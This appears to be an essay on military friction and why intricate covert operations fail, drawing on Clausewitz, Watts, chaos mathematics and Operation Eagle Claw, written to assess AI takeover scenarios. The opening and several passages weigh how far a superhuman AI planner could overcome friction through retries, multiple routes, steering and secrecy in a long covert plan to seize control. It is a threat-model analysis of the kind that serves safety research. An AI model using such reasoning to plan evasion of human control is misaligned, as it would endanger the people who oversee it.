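# Friction in war and how often intricate covert and military operations fail

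## Friction, fog and plans with many stages

In the theory of war, friction is everything that keeps a plan from being carried out as intended, including breakdowns, bad weather, errors, fear, delay and the behaviour of other people. Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), a Prussian officer who served against Napoleon, gave the word this meaning. He spent his last years on a long manuscript, which his widow, Marie von Brühl, published in 1832 as *Vom Kriege* (*On War*). Soldiers still use the term, usually in the phrase "fog and friction".

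How often do intricate military and covert operations fail, and would a planner far more capable than any human general fail less often? (A covert operation is one whose sponsor means to hide its role.) Both questions bear on the debate about AI takeover, meaning AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity against its will. Many takeover scenarios depend on a long, secret plan. If friction is inherent in such operations and defeats these plans no matter who makes them, those scenarios are less likely than they look on paper, and we should expect to see failed attempts before a successful one. If friction mostly reflects the limits of human planners, the long record of botched raids and landings is poor evidence about what a better planner could do.

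### Friction in Clausewitz

Clausewitz's first known use of the word "friction" described disagreement among colleagues on his own side. Watts (2004), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, traces it to a letter that Clausewitz wrote to Marie, his future wife, in September 1806, less than three weeks before France crushed Prussia at Jena and Auerstedt. The Prussian army then had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff, and Clausewitz complained that "constant friction with the opinions of others" was wearing down his mentor, Gerhard von Scharnhorst.

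In an 1812 essay for the Prussian crown prince, Clausewitz compared the conduct of war to "an intricate machine with tremendous friction" (quoted in Garard, 2023, *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction*). He listed eight sources of friction: too little knowledge of the enemy, rumours, uncertainty about one's own strength and position, troops' tendency to exaggerate their difficulties, the gap between expectation and reality, an army weaker than it looks on paper, trouble with supply, and the temptation to drop a good plan at the sight of the battlefield. About half are failures of knowledge, but the others, especially supply, would trouble even a commander who knew everything.

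Clausewitz's mature account of friction takes up one short chapter of *On War*, the seventh of Book I. "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," he wrote, and he gave the example of a traveller who towards evening expects to cover the last two stages of his day's journey. The distance is four or five leagues on the high road with hired post-horses, which should be easy. At the last station but one he finds no horses, or bad ones. Then come hills, poor roads and a dark night, and he is glad just to reach the next station and its miserable lodgings. No single obstacle was serious or worth writing into a plan, but their effects accumulated.

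More can go wrong for an army than for a traveller because an army is made up of many people. Clausewitz argued that even a battalion, which in theory moves as one on its commander's orders, remains a group of individuals, and the least important of them can cause a delay. Danger and exhaustion make each of them less reliable. Friction can arise anywhere in an army and is always subject to chance, whereas in a machine it is confined to a few points that an engineer can find and grease. He thought friction was the only concept that broadly captures the difference between real war and war on paper.

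Clausewitz used "friction" in two senses, which has confused readers since. In the narrow sense, it means the resistance inside one's own forces. In the wide sense, which he called "general friction" in the closing chapter of Book I of *On War*, it also includes danger, physical effort and information. The wide sense is the useful one for judging plans, because panic can ruin a plan as thoroughly as a broken axle can.

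As Garard observes, the traveller is not at war, so nobody is trying to stop him. Clausewitz dealt with the opponent mainly in Book II, where he named the enemy's "living reaction" as a separate peculiarity of war that works against any regular plan. An operation therefore faces both the enemy's reaction and friction, which would remain even if nobody opposed the operation.

Clausewitz thought that a commander with a strong will could overcome friction, but would wear down his own army in doing so. A good general knows about friction, overcomes it where he can, and does not demand a precision that it makes impossible. He cannot acquire this knowledge from theory. Clausewitz thought that only an army's habituation to war could reduce friction, and that peacetime exercises were a weak substitute, though much better than mechanical drill. Writers disagree about whether anything else could remove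 friction. Watts, for one, holds that it is inherent in combat and that technology will not eliminate it.

Clausewitz did not believe that anyone could measure friction's effects, since he attributed them largely to chance. The American military historian Trevor Dupuy tried to measure them. According to the Dupuy Institute, he noticed that a company of 200 soldiers has about seven times the average exposure to enemy fire of an army group of 100,000, but its casualty rate in intensive combat can be up to seventy times as high. He attributed the remaining factor of ten to friction, arguing that it accumulates as soldiers combine into larger units and keeps their weapons further below their theoretical lethality. The inference is loose, because the part of the gap that exposure doesn't explain could have several causes. Dupuy regarded the work as only a beginning. Nobody has a direct measure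 of friction, so in practice the success or failure of operations has to serve as a proxy.

### Fog, and the two meanings of "intelligence"

Clausewitz never used the phrase "fog of war", even in German, though many people credit him with it (The Bulwark's *The ‘Fog of War’ Is No Excuse*, among other places, makes this correction). In his chapter on friction, fog is literal weather that hides the enemy, keeps a battery from firing at the right moment and stops a report from reaching the general. The more famous passage is in the chapter on military genius, where he judged that three-fourths of the things on which action in war depends lie hidden in "clouds of great uncertainty". That wording comes from the 1873 translation. The German word is *Nebel*, which the standard modern translation, by Michael Howard and Peter Paret, renders as "fog". In Book II, Clausewitz wrote that commanders plan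 in a kind of twilight, which like fog or moonshine makes things look larger and stranger than they are. The first known military definition of the full phrase dates from 1896, when Sir Lonsdale Hale, a retired British colonel, applied it to commanders' ignorance of the real strength and position of both foes and friends.

Fog is missing, late or false information about the enemy, the surroundings and one's own forces. It is one source of friction, and Clausewitz ranked the difficulty of seeing things correctly among the greatest. Weather is another. In one of his examples, a battalion arrives late because rain has turned a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. A general who knew about the rain beforehand could undo part of the harm by starting the battalion earlier, but the march would still take eight hours.

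Clausewitz observed that commanders can become less sure as they learn more, because news in war arrives piece by piece and each piece reopens a decision they thought they had made. In his chapter on information, he added that most reports are false and that fear multiplies the falsehoods. An inexperienced officer is lucky if his reports contradict one another, because he then examines them, but he is much worse off when one false report confirms the next.

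Howard and Paret's translation uses "intelligence" in two senses that are easy to confuse. In the title of that chapter, which the 1873 translation gives as "Information in War", the word has its military sense of what one knows about the enemy and his country. In the passage on fog, where Clausewitz calls for "a skilled intelligence" to scent out the truth, it means a quality of mind. *Cognitive ability* is skill at reasoning, planning and learning, while *information* is what a planner knows about the situation. A brilliant general with no scouts has a lot of cognitive ability but little information.

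Much of the argument about capable planners depends on distinguishing better reasoning from better information. Someone who expects a superhuman planner to overcome friction may mean that it would draw better conclusions from the same reports, or that it would have better reports. Good reasoning can produce information, by inferring more from fragments or choosing better where to look, but evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other. For example, a war in which only one army has satellites tests the effect of better information, since both armies may have generals of ordinary talent.

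Clausewitz had mixed views on the value of cognitive ability in war. He wrote that uncertainty calls for "a fine and penetrating mind", and that an average intellect may sometimes hit on the truth by accident, but its lack of understanding will show over many cases. In the same chapter, he wrote that resolution, the capacity to act despite doubt, belongs more to a strong mind than to a brilliant one, and that some very clever people have none. He was writing about humans, and it is hard to say how much of this applies to a planner without human nerves.

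Planners also cause some of the friction in war. In *Fifty Shades of Friction*, Clodfelter (2016) studied the crews of American B-52 bombers in the Vietnam War, drawing on survey answers from 85 of them. He argues that nobody can eliminate friction completely, but that part of what the crews met came from decisions political and military leaders made before takeoff. Those leaders sent them to war in a bomber built for nuclear strikes and never gave them a clear definition of success, which added to the crews' uncertainty and stress. Better planning could have spared them some of that, even though planners couldn't control the weather over Hanoi.

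### The arithmetic of stages

Intricate plans have a further weakness that is purely a matter of multiplication. Call a step a *stage* if it must succeed before the next can begin. The chance that a plan of *n* stages works is the chance that the first succeeds, times the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on to the end:

P(plan works) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁ and S₂) × … × P(Sₙ | all earlier stages)

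The vertical bar means "given". If each of these chances has the same value *p*, the product is *n* copies of *p* multiplied together, or *pⁿ*.

| Chance of each stage, given the earlier ones | 5 stages | 10 stages | 20 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

A planner who is 90% sure of every stage in a ten-stage plan should expect the plan to fail about two times in three. Most people do not sense this intuitively. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, ran two experiments on how people judge the chance that several events will all occur. As people gained experience with the separate events, their estimates tracked the true probabilities more closely from case to case but stayed too high. Memory aids that displayed the separate probabilities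 reduced the error. These results may well not carry over to staff officers, but if they do, a veteran of every component of a raid may still overrate the raid's chance of success. A planner with a better working memory would overrate it less and so know better which plans to refuse.

The table also gives some support to high expectations of a capable planner. Raising each stage's chance of success from 90% to 99% raises a twenty-stage plan's chance from 12% to 82%, because small gains compound. The question is whether a planner's ability can add those nine points at each stage, or whether they depend on things outside the planner's control, such as the weather.

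The formula is easy to misuse, usually by forgetting that each stage's probability must be the chance of passing it given that the earlier stages have been passed. Before the 2016 American primaries, the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at about 2%. van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, summarises the objection of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI: a candidate who has already passed five stages probably has a much better than even chance at the sixth. The same objection appears in *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets implied 74%. The low initial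 forecast may have been reasonable, but it was a mistake to assume that Trump's chance at each remaining stage would still be 50% after he had passed four.

The same holds for a raid. A team that has crossed a border unseen and got past three patrols probably has good leaders or a careless enemy, so it is more likely to succeed in the later stages. But delays can lower its chances, because a force that gets through the early stages two hours late has two hours less of darkness for the rest.

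Stages may also share a *common cause*, one event that makes several parts of a plan fail together. Suppose a storm has a 10% chance of arriving and would wreck all ten stages, and nothing else can go wrong. Each stage has a 90% chance of success, and so does the whole plan, because if the first stage succeeds there is no storm and the rest will succeed too. Multiplying the ten chances as if the stages were independent would give about 35%, which makes the plan look riskier than it is. With backups, the same mistake makes a plan look safer than it is. Two aircraft that each fail one time in ten, independently, will both fail one time in a hundred. If only the storm can stop them, they will both fail one time in ten, so the second aircraft adds no protection.

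Multiplying the stages' success rates together assumes that each stage gets only one attempt. If every stage allows one independent second try, a 90% stage becomes a 99% stage, and the ten-stage plan's chance of success rises from 35% to 90%. People manage to complete long projects because they notice when something has gone wrong and do it again. But a retry requires time, spare means and a failure that is both detected and survivable. Covert operations are less likely to meet the last condition, because a failed stage may reveal the operation to the opponent. The table is more accurate for plans with more stages that can't be retried, and planners who have a choice will choose plans with few such stages.

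A plan is also only one route to a goal. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, there is a 65% chance that at least one works. This matters if an AI system could try several routes, or if many systems could each try one. But listing alternatives can make any outcome look likely, since the routes may share a cause of failure and the 10% may be too high. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes this as the reverse of another error, in which an event looks impossible because it has been split into many stages and the chance of each slightly underestimated.

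### Base rates, and the kinds of evidence

Anyone can bend stage-by-stage estimates in either direction, so it helps to compare them with the *base rate*, the share of comparable past attempts that succeeded or failed. Choosing the comparable attempts, known as the *reference class*, is difficult because one operation usually fits several classes. A night helicopter raid to free hostages in a distant country is a hostage rescue, a long-range helicopter operation and a raid on hostile territory, and there is no reason to expect those classes to have the same failure rate. A narrow class resembles the planned operation more closely but may contain only a handful of examples, so its failure rate is less stable than that of a wider class.

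The difficulty is worse for an AI takeover, because no reference class drawn from military history contains a planner far more capable than every human. We can count how often human plans failed, but applying that count to a different kind of planner requires a view of why they failed. Any estimate of how often an AI's plans would fail therefore depends partly on whether greater ability would have prevented the human failures.

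Each kind of evidence has its own weaknesses. Theory can identify causes of failure but not how often they occur. A detailed inquiry into one disaster can trace the failure from stage to stage, but investigators who know the ending tend to find it foreseeable, and disasters are more likely to prompt inquiries in the first place. Famous successes suffer from the same *selection effect*: the visible cases are not a fair sample of those that people attempted or considered. Counting many operations reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a count may miss covert operations that worked perfectly and leaves out plans that a sensible officer rejected. Wars between a well-informed army and a poorly informed one come closer to an experiment, but the better-informed side usually also had more money, better weapons and better training, and these wars compare different levels of information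 rather than different planners. Tests of AI systems do compare different planners, but mostly in games and software, where the rules are fixed and there are few breakdowns, frightened soldiers or wet roads.

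## Theories of where friction comes from and whether it can be removed

Barry Watts, a retired US Air Force lieutenant colonel who flew F-4 fighters over North Vietnam, made the most detailed modern case that friction is permanent in a study first published in 1996. Some American officers at that time expected sensors and computer networks to let a commander "see and understand everything on a battlefield". Watts thought no technology could do this. He also thought it mattered less than they supposed, because a commander can win despite friction if the enemy suffers more of it.

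His argument was about better equipment, such as radar, rather than better reasoning, so we need to re-examine each of his points before applying it to a more capable planner.

### Eight sources of friction

Clausewitz's lists of friction's sources overlap and don't quite agree, so Watts reworked them into a list of eight. Watts did not sort the eight by where they arise, but doing so helps in judging what a better planner could change. In the table below, the *planner* is whoever designs and directs the operation, and the *organisation* is the people and machines that carry it out.

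| Source of friction | Where it mainly arises |
|---|---|
| Danger, which impairs thought and action | The organisation |
| Physical exertion | The organisation |
| Uncertain or false information | The planner, the organisation, the opponent and the physical world |
| Resistance inside one's own forces | The organisation |
| Chance events that nobody could readily foresee | The physical world, and people on every side |
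| Physical and political limits on the use of force | The physical world and the planner's own government |
| Unpredictable interaction with the enemy | The opponent |
| A mismatch between ends and means | The planner |

Only the mismatch between ends and means comes entirely from the planner. Watts's example is the American war in Vietnam. The United States wanted to build a South Vietnamese state that could defend itself, but neither the army's search-and-destroy operations nor the gradual bombing of the North was a suitable way to do that. Better judgement alone might have corrected this mismatch.

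Danger, exertion and internal resistance arise among the people who carry out the plan. Planners cannot eliminate fatigue, but a good planner can ask less of soldiers and leave slack in the timetable.

Later in the study, Watts reduced the eight sources to three: the physical and mental limits of human beings, the scattering of information across people, places and times, and the *nonlinearity* of combat, which lets small causes have very large effects. In his view, danger and bad intelligence follow from these three, and chance enters through all of them. He argued separately that each is permanent, and added an argument from the history of surprise attacks. His case is indirect, as he admitted, because nobody can collect data on future wars.

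### Surprise, scattered knowledge and tired soldiers

Surprise attacks keep happening even though governments have spent heavily on preventing them. Watts relies here on Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor. Before the attack in December 1941, American codebreakers could read Japan's top-priority diplomatic code, and the American embassy in Tokyo was sending home good analysis. Wohlstetter concluded that the United States lacked little except the date, a list of targets and a correct estimate of how desperate and daring the Japanese were. But the useful signals were mixed in with many useless ones, and officers tended to notice those that fitted what they already expected. News of the attack reached Manila nine or ten hours before Japanese aircraft struck there, but American commanders were still slow to react, partly because they wrongly believed that Japanese fighters on Formosa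 (now Taiwan) lacked the range.

Better technology did not end friction. In 1973, Egypt and Syria surprised both Israel and American intelligence, even though the Americans had reconnaissance satellites. In 1990, the emir of Kuwait received American photographs of Iraqi forces massing on his border, but the day before they invaded he was still convinced Saddam Hussein was bluffing.

Watts reasons that surprise and friction have the same causes, so if nobody can abolish surprise, nobody can abolish friction either. That seems right, but it leaves open how much friction can be reduced. Wohlstetter thought people might reduce the uncertainties behind surprise. Some come from the planner, and a better reasoner might be less prone to fit each report to its expectations. Others come from the opponent, and better reasoning helps less with those. Historians now think the Arab leaders were preparing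 to attack in May 1973 and changed their minds at the last moment. An analyst who read those preparations perfectly would have raised a false alarm, and would have had less credibility in October, when the attack came.

These examples also complicate the argument that friction makes secret plans likely to fail. In every one, the defender faced the most uncertainty, and the people who had planned the surprise benefited from it.

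The argument about scattered information comes from economics. Friedrich Hayek held that no central planner could gather the knowledge that a market uses, because it is scattered among millions of people and some of it comes into existence only when a particular person faces a particular choice. Watts thinks that armies are similar. Much of what a good squadron knows is *tacit knowledge*, Michael Polanyi's term for what people know but can't fully put into words, such as how to recognise a friend's face. Aircrew who fly together learn how their crewmates will react in an emergency, which no headquarters can record in a database.

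Other knowledge becomes available only later. After the Gulf War of 1991, analysts argued for years about whether the American-led coalition had damaged Iraq's Republican Guard enough to stop it threatening neighbouring countries. They got their answer in October 1994, when Guard units with surviving tanks deployed against Kuwait again. The answer depended partly on what Saddam Hussein would decide to do, so no amount of data could have provided it in 1991.

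This friction lies in the organisation and the opponent, so a cleverer planner at the top would not be enough to remove it. But the argument is weaker for an operation with few participants, who have less to tell one another. Armies can also partly remedy the problem by letting the people who hold the knowledge make the decisions. Watts credits the German general staff's emphasis on individual initiative with easing friction in this way. Hayek's point is therefore strongest against plans that a distant headquarters controls in detail.

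Watts illustrates one source of friction, the limits of human bodies and minds, with the last night of the coalition's ground offensive in 1991. Many key commanders had hardly slept since the offensive began four days earlier. Headquarters staff had started to lose track of where their own units were, and one corps failed to take a road junction that the theatre commander wanted. This reminded Richard Swain, the historian of the US Third Army, of a remark that the men of the Confederate Army of Northern Virginia could stand almost anything for four days but nearly always cracked on the fifth. Watts infers that the limit on continuous operations is a product of human evolution and has not changed in 130 years.

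Two armies are weak evidence for a constant, and Watts concedes that units can last longer if they find time to sleep, but nobody disputes that exhaustion and fear make people worse at their jobs. A more important qualification is his own statement that technology can't remove these limits "so long as we remain human". Of all his arguments, this one applies least to a planner that isn't human, but it would still apply both to any people carrying out that planner's orders and to the people trying to stop them.

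### War as a nonlinear system

In a linear system, output is proportional to input and the whole is the sum of its parts, so anyone who understands the parts understands the whole. Beyerchen (1992), in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War*, argues that Clausewitz saw war as nonlinear long before anyone had the mathematics for it, and that this is why soldiers and theorists find him hard to absorb. They look for predictions in *On War*, but Clausewitz argues that war can't be predicted precisely.

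Beyerchen's favourite evidence is a metaphor at the end of the book's first chapter, where Clausewitz names three tendencies in war, roughly popular passion, chance and political purpose, and asks for a theory that hovers among them like an object suspended between three magnets. A real pendulum above three equal magnets darts from one to another on a long, tangled path before it comes to rest. It obeys Newton's laws throughout, yet nobody can make it trace the same path twice, because an immeasurably small difference in the release changes the route. An observer can predict the general kind of pattern but not the actual path.

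In this reading, unpredictability enters war by three routes, one of which is interaction. Clausewitz compared war to wrestling, in which wrestlers get into positions that neither could hold without the other's weight. An opponent in war reacts and anticipates, and unlike a chess player may also try to change the rules. Reactions also reinforce themselves. When a beaten army loses heart, its men desert and abandon weapons, which lowers morale further.

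Friction also makes war unpredictable, and Beyerchen divides it into two effects. The first is resistance, which drains an army's effort much as friction in a machine turns motion into heat, so commanders must keep adding effort through training, inspection and will. The second is noise, which garbles orders on the way down and reports on the way up. In either case small failures can grow, as in the proverb about the kingdom lost for want of a horseshoe nail. The proverb leaves out the worst problem, that nobody can calculate beforehand which nail will matter.

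Finally, Beyerchen turns to chance, borrowing three kinds from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré. The first is statistical, like the failure rate of a large stock of engines. The second arises when a cause too small to notice grows into a large effect, and the third comes from blind spots in our analysis. These call for different precautions. A planner who knows how often engines fail can bring spares, but can't use failure rates to identify the one messenger whose delay will lose a battle.

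In 1991, James Dewar, James Gillogly and Mario Juncosa of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used a very simple computer model, which Watts describes, to test how easily a fight can become unpredictable in this sense. Two armies, Red and Blue, shoot at each other in steps, and each loses troops in proportion to the other's numbers. A side calls for reinforcements when the balance of forces or its own losses pass a set threshold, and they arrive 70 steps later. It withdraws and loses once it passes another threshold.

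When Blue started with 830 troops, it won every battle until Red's starting strength reached about 2,700, and above that Red always won, as expected. When Blue started with 500, there was no single threshold. Red won with as few as 884 troops and lost with as many as 1,623, and the winner changed back and forth in between. The three researchers checked that rounding errors were not responsible. When they fixed the reinforcements in advance, instead of letting them depend on how the battle was going, the erratic behaviour generally disappeared.

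So in this model the chaos came from decisions that responded to events. Watts takes the result as a sign that combat is structurally unpredictable and that technology can't change this. The model's designers were more careful and warned against assuming that real battles behave like their equations. The model is also deterministic, so anyone with the program and the exact starting numbers could run it to learn the winner. The outcome would be unpredictable only to a commander who lacked an exact count of the enemy, as all real commanders do. And the battles with 830 Blue troops were perfectly orderly, so a planner in that world who couldn't predict the chaotic battles could still try to fight only the orderly ones.

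### Relative friction

Friction may be permanent, but it affects both sides. Watts proposes that *relative friction*, the difference between one side's friction and its opponent's, matters most at any moment in combat. He calls the goal of eliminating one's own friction a "false issue".

Watts illustrates this with the German conquest of France in May 1940. The Germans had plenty of friction and let some 338,000 Allied troops escape from Dunkirk. But they decided and moved so much faster than the French and British that within days the campaign was like a chess game in which one player makes two moves for each of the other's. Watts suggests two rough measures of such an imbalance, which are how long each side takes to complete a cycle of decision and action and how many workable options it still has. By the end, the losers of 1940 could do little more than save what troops they could. He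 concedes that neither measure captures the whole of friction. Some of his best support comes from air combat, where most losing crews did not notice their attacker in time.

The idea became official American policy for a while. *Joint Vision 2020*, a Pentagon statement of how the armed forces should develop, accepted that nobody can eliminate friction's basic sources and called for a "frictional imbalance" in America's favour.

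If relative friction decides outcomes, the fact that friction is permanent is poor evidence that elaborate plans will fail. An attacker can blunder through a plan and succeed because the defender blunders more. But relative friction matters more in some parts of an operation than in others. Aircraft that have to cross a desert before the enemy knows they are coming need low friction in absolute terms, because the enemy's confusion won't prevent engine failures. The two sides' tasks may also be unequal, since a secret operation may need every stage to work, while a muddled defender may need only one lucky discovery.

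John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became an influential theorist of war, thought that Clausewitz had missed the offensive use of friction. In a note in the margin of his copy of *On War*, quoted by Garard, he asked why a commander shouldn't magnify the enemy's friction as well as overcome his own. In a 1989 lecture to Marine Corps officers, according to The Strategy Bridge's *John Boyd on Clausewitz*, he agreed that anyone who leaves out friction isn't talking about real war. But he disliked the remedy of simplifying everything and drilling troops in fixed routines, because routine makes an army predictable and so reduces the enemy's friction. He also objected to the advice to move with the utmost speed, because speed matters only relative to the enemy's. Boyd preferred to break the connections that hold an opponent together. In a briefing slide quoted by Spinuzzi (2015), he described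 creating many "non-cooperative, or conflicting, centers of gravity" on the other side, so that it can no longer act as a whole.

Garard, defending Clausewitz, argues that a commander who can't be certain of his own army's condition can hardly know enough about the enemy's to disrupt it as he intends. She adds that friction is a condition of acting in war, not something one side can unleash on the other. She allows that an adversary can create situations that bring more danger and uncertainty, so this part of the dispute is largely about words. There is still a practical disagreement about where to put one's effort first, and she sides with Clausewitz in favour of fixing the problems in one's own army.

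Both of them have a point about covert operations. *Operational security*, the measures that keep a plan secret, increases the opponent's friction, as Boyd wanted. But radio silence and telling each participant only his own part also leave one's own side knowing less, so nobody may be able to notice that two parts of the plan don't fit. A more capable planner might balance secrecy and coordination better, but it would still have to trade one against the other as long as it depended on people who had to talk to one another.

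### Technology that removes friction and adds it

*Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* (Gardner, 2024) describes a "paradox of technology". New sensors, networks, autonomous machines and computers appear to reduce some of the friction caused by human limits and uncertainty, but they amplify other kinds and may introduce new ones through new sources of unpredictability. Gardner expects friction to remain part of war for as long as humans take part in it.

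Watts had made a similar forecast. He expected friction that technology removed from one place to "balloon" in others, often where nobody was looking. An army that depends on digital networks gives a clever enemy a new way to feed it false information. The army may also confuse itself with more data than anyone can absorb, and commanders who can see more may feel pressed to make life-or-death decisions in less time.

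Each new machine plausibly brings new ways to fail, but nobody can show that the new failures cancel out the gains without a way to measure friction. A radio can break down or give away its user's position, but an army with radios still passes orders faster than one with horsemen. The history of technology in war suggests that friction changes form, but one side could still have much less of it.

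### The pinball calculation

Most of these arguments depend on human beings somewhere in the system. A stricter version would apply to any planner, human or not. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant could calculate the entire past and future. Watts thinks nonlinear dynamics has ruled out this idea, because anything short of perfect knowledge of the present can lead to hopeless forecasts.

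*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), written by researcher Jeffrey Heninger for the group AI Impacts, illustrates this with a calculation. It reduces pinball to three round discs at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The ball rolls on a flat, frictionless board and bounces off the discs without losing speed, and the aim is to keep it bouncing among them for as long as possible. Each disc has radius *R*, and the gap between any two is *L*.

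Imagine two balls launched along parallel paths a tiny distance *db₀* apart. They strike the curved surface of the first disc at slightly different points, where the surface faces in slightly different directions. If the angle of the surface differs by *dθ*, then

*db₀* = *R* cos *θ* × *dθ*

where *θ* is the angle at which the ball strikes. A bounce doubles the difference in angle, so the two paths leave the disc at an angle of 2*dθ* to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disc, the distance between them is at least

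*db₁* ≥ 2*L* × *dθ* ≥ (2*L*/*R*) × *db₀*

The last step holds because cos *θ* is never more than 1. With discs of radius 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm, 2*L*/*R* is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5, and *N* bounces multiply it by at least 5ᴺ.

Suppose the error at launch is the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 2.4 × 10⁸, to 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disc, so if one ball hits the next disc in the middle, the other misses it completely.

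Better measurement helps little. The player must measure five times more precisely to predict one more bounce, so measuring 1,000 times more precisely adds only about 4.3 bounces (log 1,000 / log 5).

| Error at launch | Bounces until the error reaches 2.4 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2.0 |
| 1 micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) | 6.3 |
| 1 nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) | 10.6 |
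| 0.1 nanometres, about the width of an atom | 12.0 |

Heninger treats the width of an atom as the absolute limit on how precisely position can be measured, arguing that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle forbids anything better. That is probably too strict, since the principle allows more precision for a heavy object than for a single atom. For an 80-gram steel ball, a rough calculation puts the limit nearer to 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which is ten million times finer. But the exact limit hardly matters, because the error grows so fast that this extra precision would make only ten more bounces predictable.

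The rules of the game are school geometry, and Heninger already understands them as well as a planner of unlimited ability would, so better understanding would not make the game predictable. Such a planner might build finer cameras and smoother discs to predict the eighth bounce better than people can, but soon after that it would be guessing too.

### Steering instead of predicting

The calculation assumes that nobody touches the ball after launch. Suppose instead that a player can see the ball's position after every bounce to within a tenth of a millimetre, and can tap it back on course with about the same accuracy. The error grows to about half a millimetre by the next bounce, and the player corrects it again. In principle the game could go on indefinitely, even with measurements a million times coarser than the width of an atom. The taps can be light because the system magnifies small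 corrections as well as small errors.

Heninger points out that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flipper. They avoid the parts of the board where the motion is chaotic. He concludes that chaos limits a player's abilities and that people often improve by working where the world is more predictable. This limit applies to predicting a free-running ball, which a good player doesn't need to attempt to score highly.

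People treat the weather in the same way. Detailed forecasts can become worthless in as little as two weeks, but somebody planning a voyage doesn't need to know in March what the wind will do on a given day in June. He can wait in harbour for a good forecast for the next day, or take a ship that can stand a storm. People have always finished long projects despite living among chaotic systems, which is a reason to doubt any argument that moves directly from chaos to the failure of long plans. Such an argument would imply that people can't plan either. We also can't infer from the existence of a ceiling how close human generals already are to it.

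But steering, like retrying a failed stage, works only if the player sees the error in time and can act on it. If the player had the same eyesight but looked only after every fourth bounce, the error would grow by a factor of 625 between looks, from a tenth of a millimetre to about 6 cm, and the ball would be lost. Similarly, even a brilliant commander may learn of trouble too late to act if the force is under radio silence or has passed the point where it can turn back.

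Opponents make events harder to steer because they are trying to steer them too. They can correct for a planner's interference, sometimes faster than the planner can renew it, and they can deliberately make themselves unpredictable. If a guard chooses his route by rolling dice, a raider who doesn't see the dice can't predict it, though he might still bribe the guard or go in by another door. In a mild version of this, some pinball ramps release extra balls after a player has used them several times. Heninger guesses that designers added this feature to restore the chaos that skilled players had avoided.

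Watts ends by claiming that anyone who expects friction to lose its importance must overturn nonlinear dynamics, the second law of thermodynamics, Darwinian biology and the incompleteness theorems of the logician Kurt Gödel. This claim goes too far. Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some questions undecided, which has no bearing on friction in war. The mathematics supports the narrower claim that a chaotic system nobody corrects can be forecast only so far ahead, and that extra precision extends this limit only slowly. The limit is a dozen bounces for the pinball, about two weeks for the weather and millions of years for the planets.

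Such a horizon defeats a plan only if some stage depends on events beyond it and leaves no chance to wait, correct the plan or work around the problem. We can't determine from a theorem how many real operations contain a stage like that. That requires examining failed operations and asking, for each one, whether anybody could have forecast the event that ruined it, whether somebody did but nobody acted on the warning, and how much time was left to change course when the trouble became visible.

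## Operation Eagle Claw, Iran, 1980

In November 1979, Iranian militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Operation Eagle Claw, the American attempt to rescue them the following April, ended on its first night at a refuelling site in the Iranian desert. Eight Americans died there, and the assault force never reached Tehran.

Six senior officers, led by the retired admiral James Holloway, investigated the mission soon afterwards and reported their findings in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), usually called the Holloway report. The Joint Chiefs, who head the American armed services, were not a neutral sponsor because they had overseen the mission. But none of the six officers had taken part in it or known of it beforehand, and they could question anyone in the Defense Department. They listed everything about the mission that troubled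 them and worked out what they would have done instead, though they conceded that much of their criticism came from hindsight.

### The two-night plan

Tehran is far inland, and the helicopters could fly there unseen only in darkness, so the plan took two nights. The War Zone's *How The Iran Hostage Rescue Was Supposed To Go Down* draws on the military's after-action report and two commanders' memoirs to reconstruct the plan in enough detail to divide it into nine stages.

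| Stage | What had to happen |
|---|---|
| 1. Flight to Desert One | Eight helicopters fly nearly 600 nautical miles (about 1,100 km) from the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* to a strip of desert code-named Desert One. C-130 transport planes bring the assault force and fuel. |
| 2. Refuelling | At least six working helicopters take on fuel and soldiers in the dark. |
| 3. Flight to the hiding places | The helicopters drop the soldiers about 70 miles from Tehran before sunrise, then hide in hills 15 miles to the north. |
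| 4. Day in hiding | Nobody discovers the soldiers or the helicopters. |
| 5. Drive into Tehran | The soldiers travel to the embassy in covered trucks, past two checkpoints. |
| 6. Assault | They overcome the guards and collect the hostages, while a smaller team frees three more from the Foreign Ministry. |
| 7. Seizure of an airfield | Army Rangers fly in and capture Manzariyeh air base, about 60 miles south of Tehran. |
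| 8. Pick-up | The helicopters restart, land in a stadium across the street from the embassy and carry everyone to Manzariyeh. |
| 9. Flight out | Transport jets take everyone out of Iran. |

Most of the soldiers belonged to Delta Force, an army counterterrorist unit under Colonel Charlie Beckwith. American agents already in Iran would lead them to a remote dry riverbed, where they would spend the day, and bring vehicles in the evening. Beckwith would drive ahead to look at the embassy. The others would follow at about 8:30 p.m., hidden behind false walls in the backs of the trucks. Farsi speakers would talk to the guards at the checkpoints, and if the guards insisted on a search, the soldiers would tie them up and take them along.

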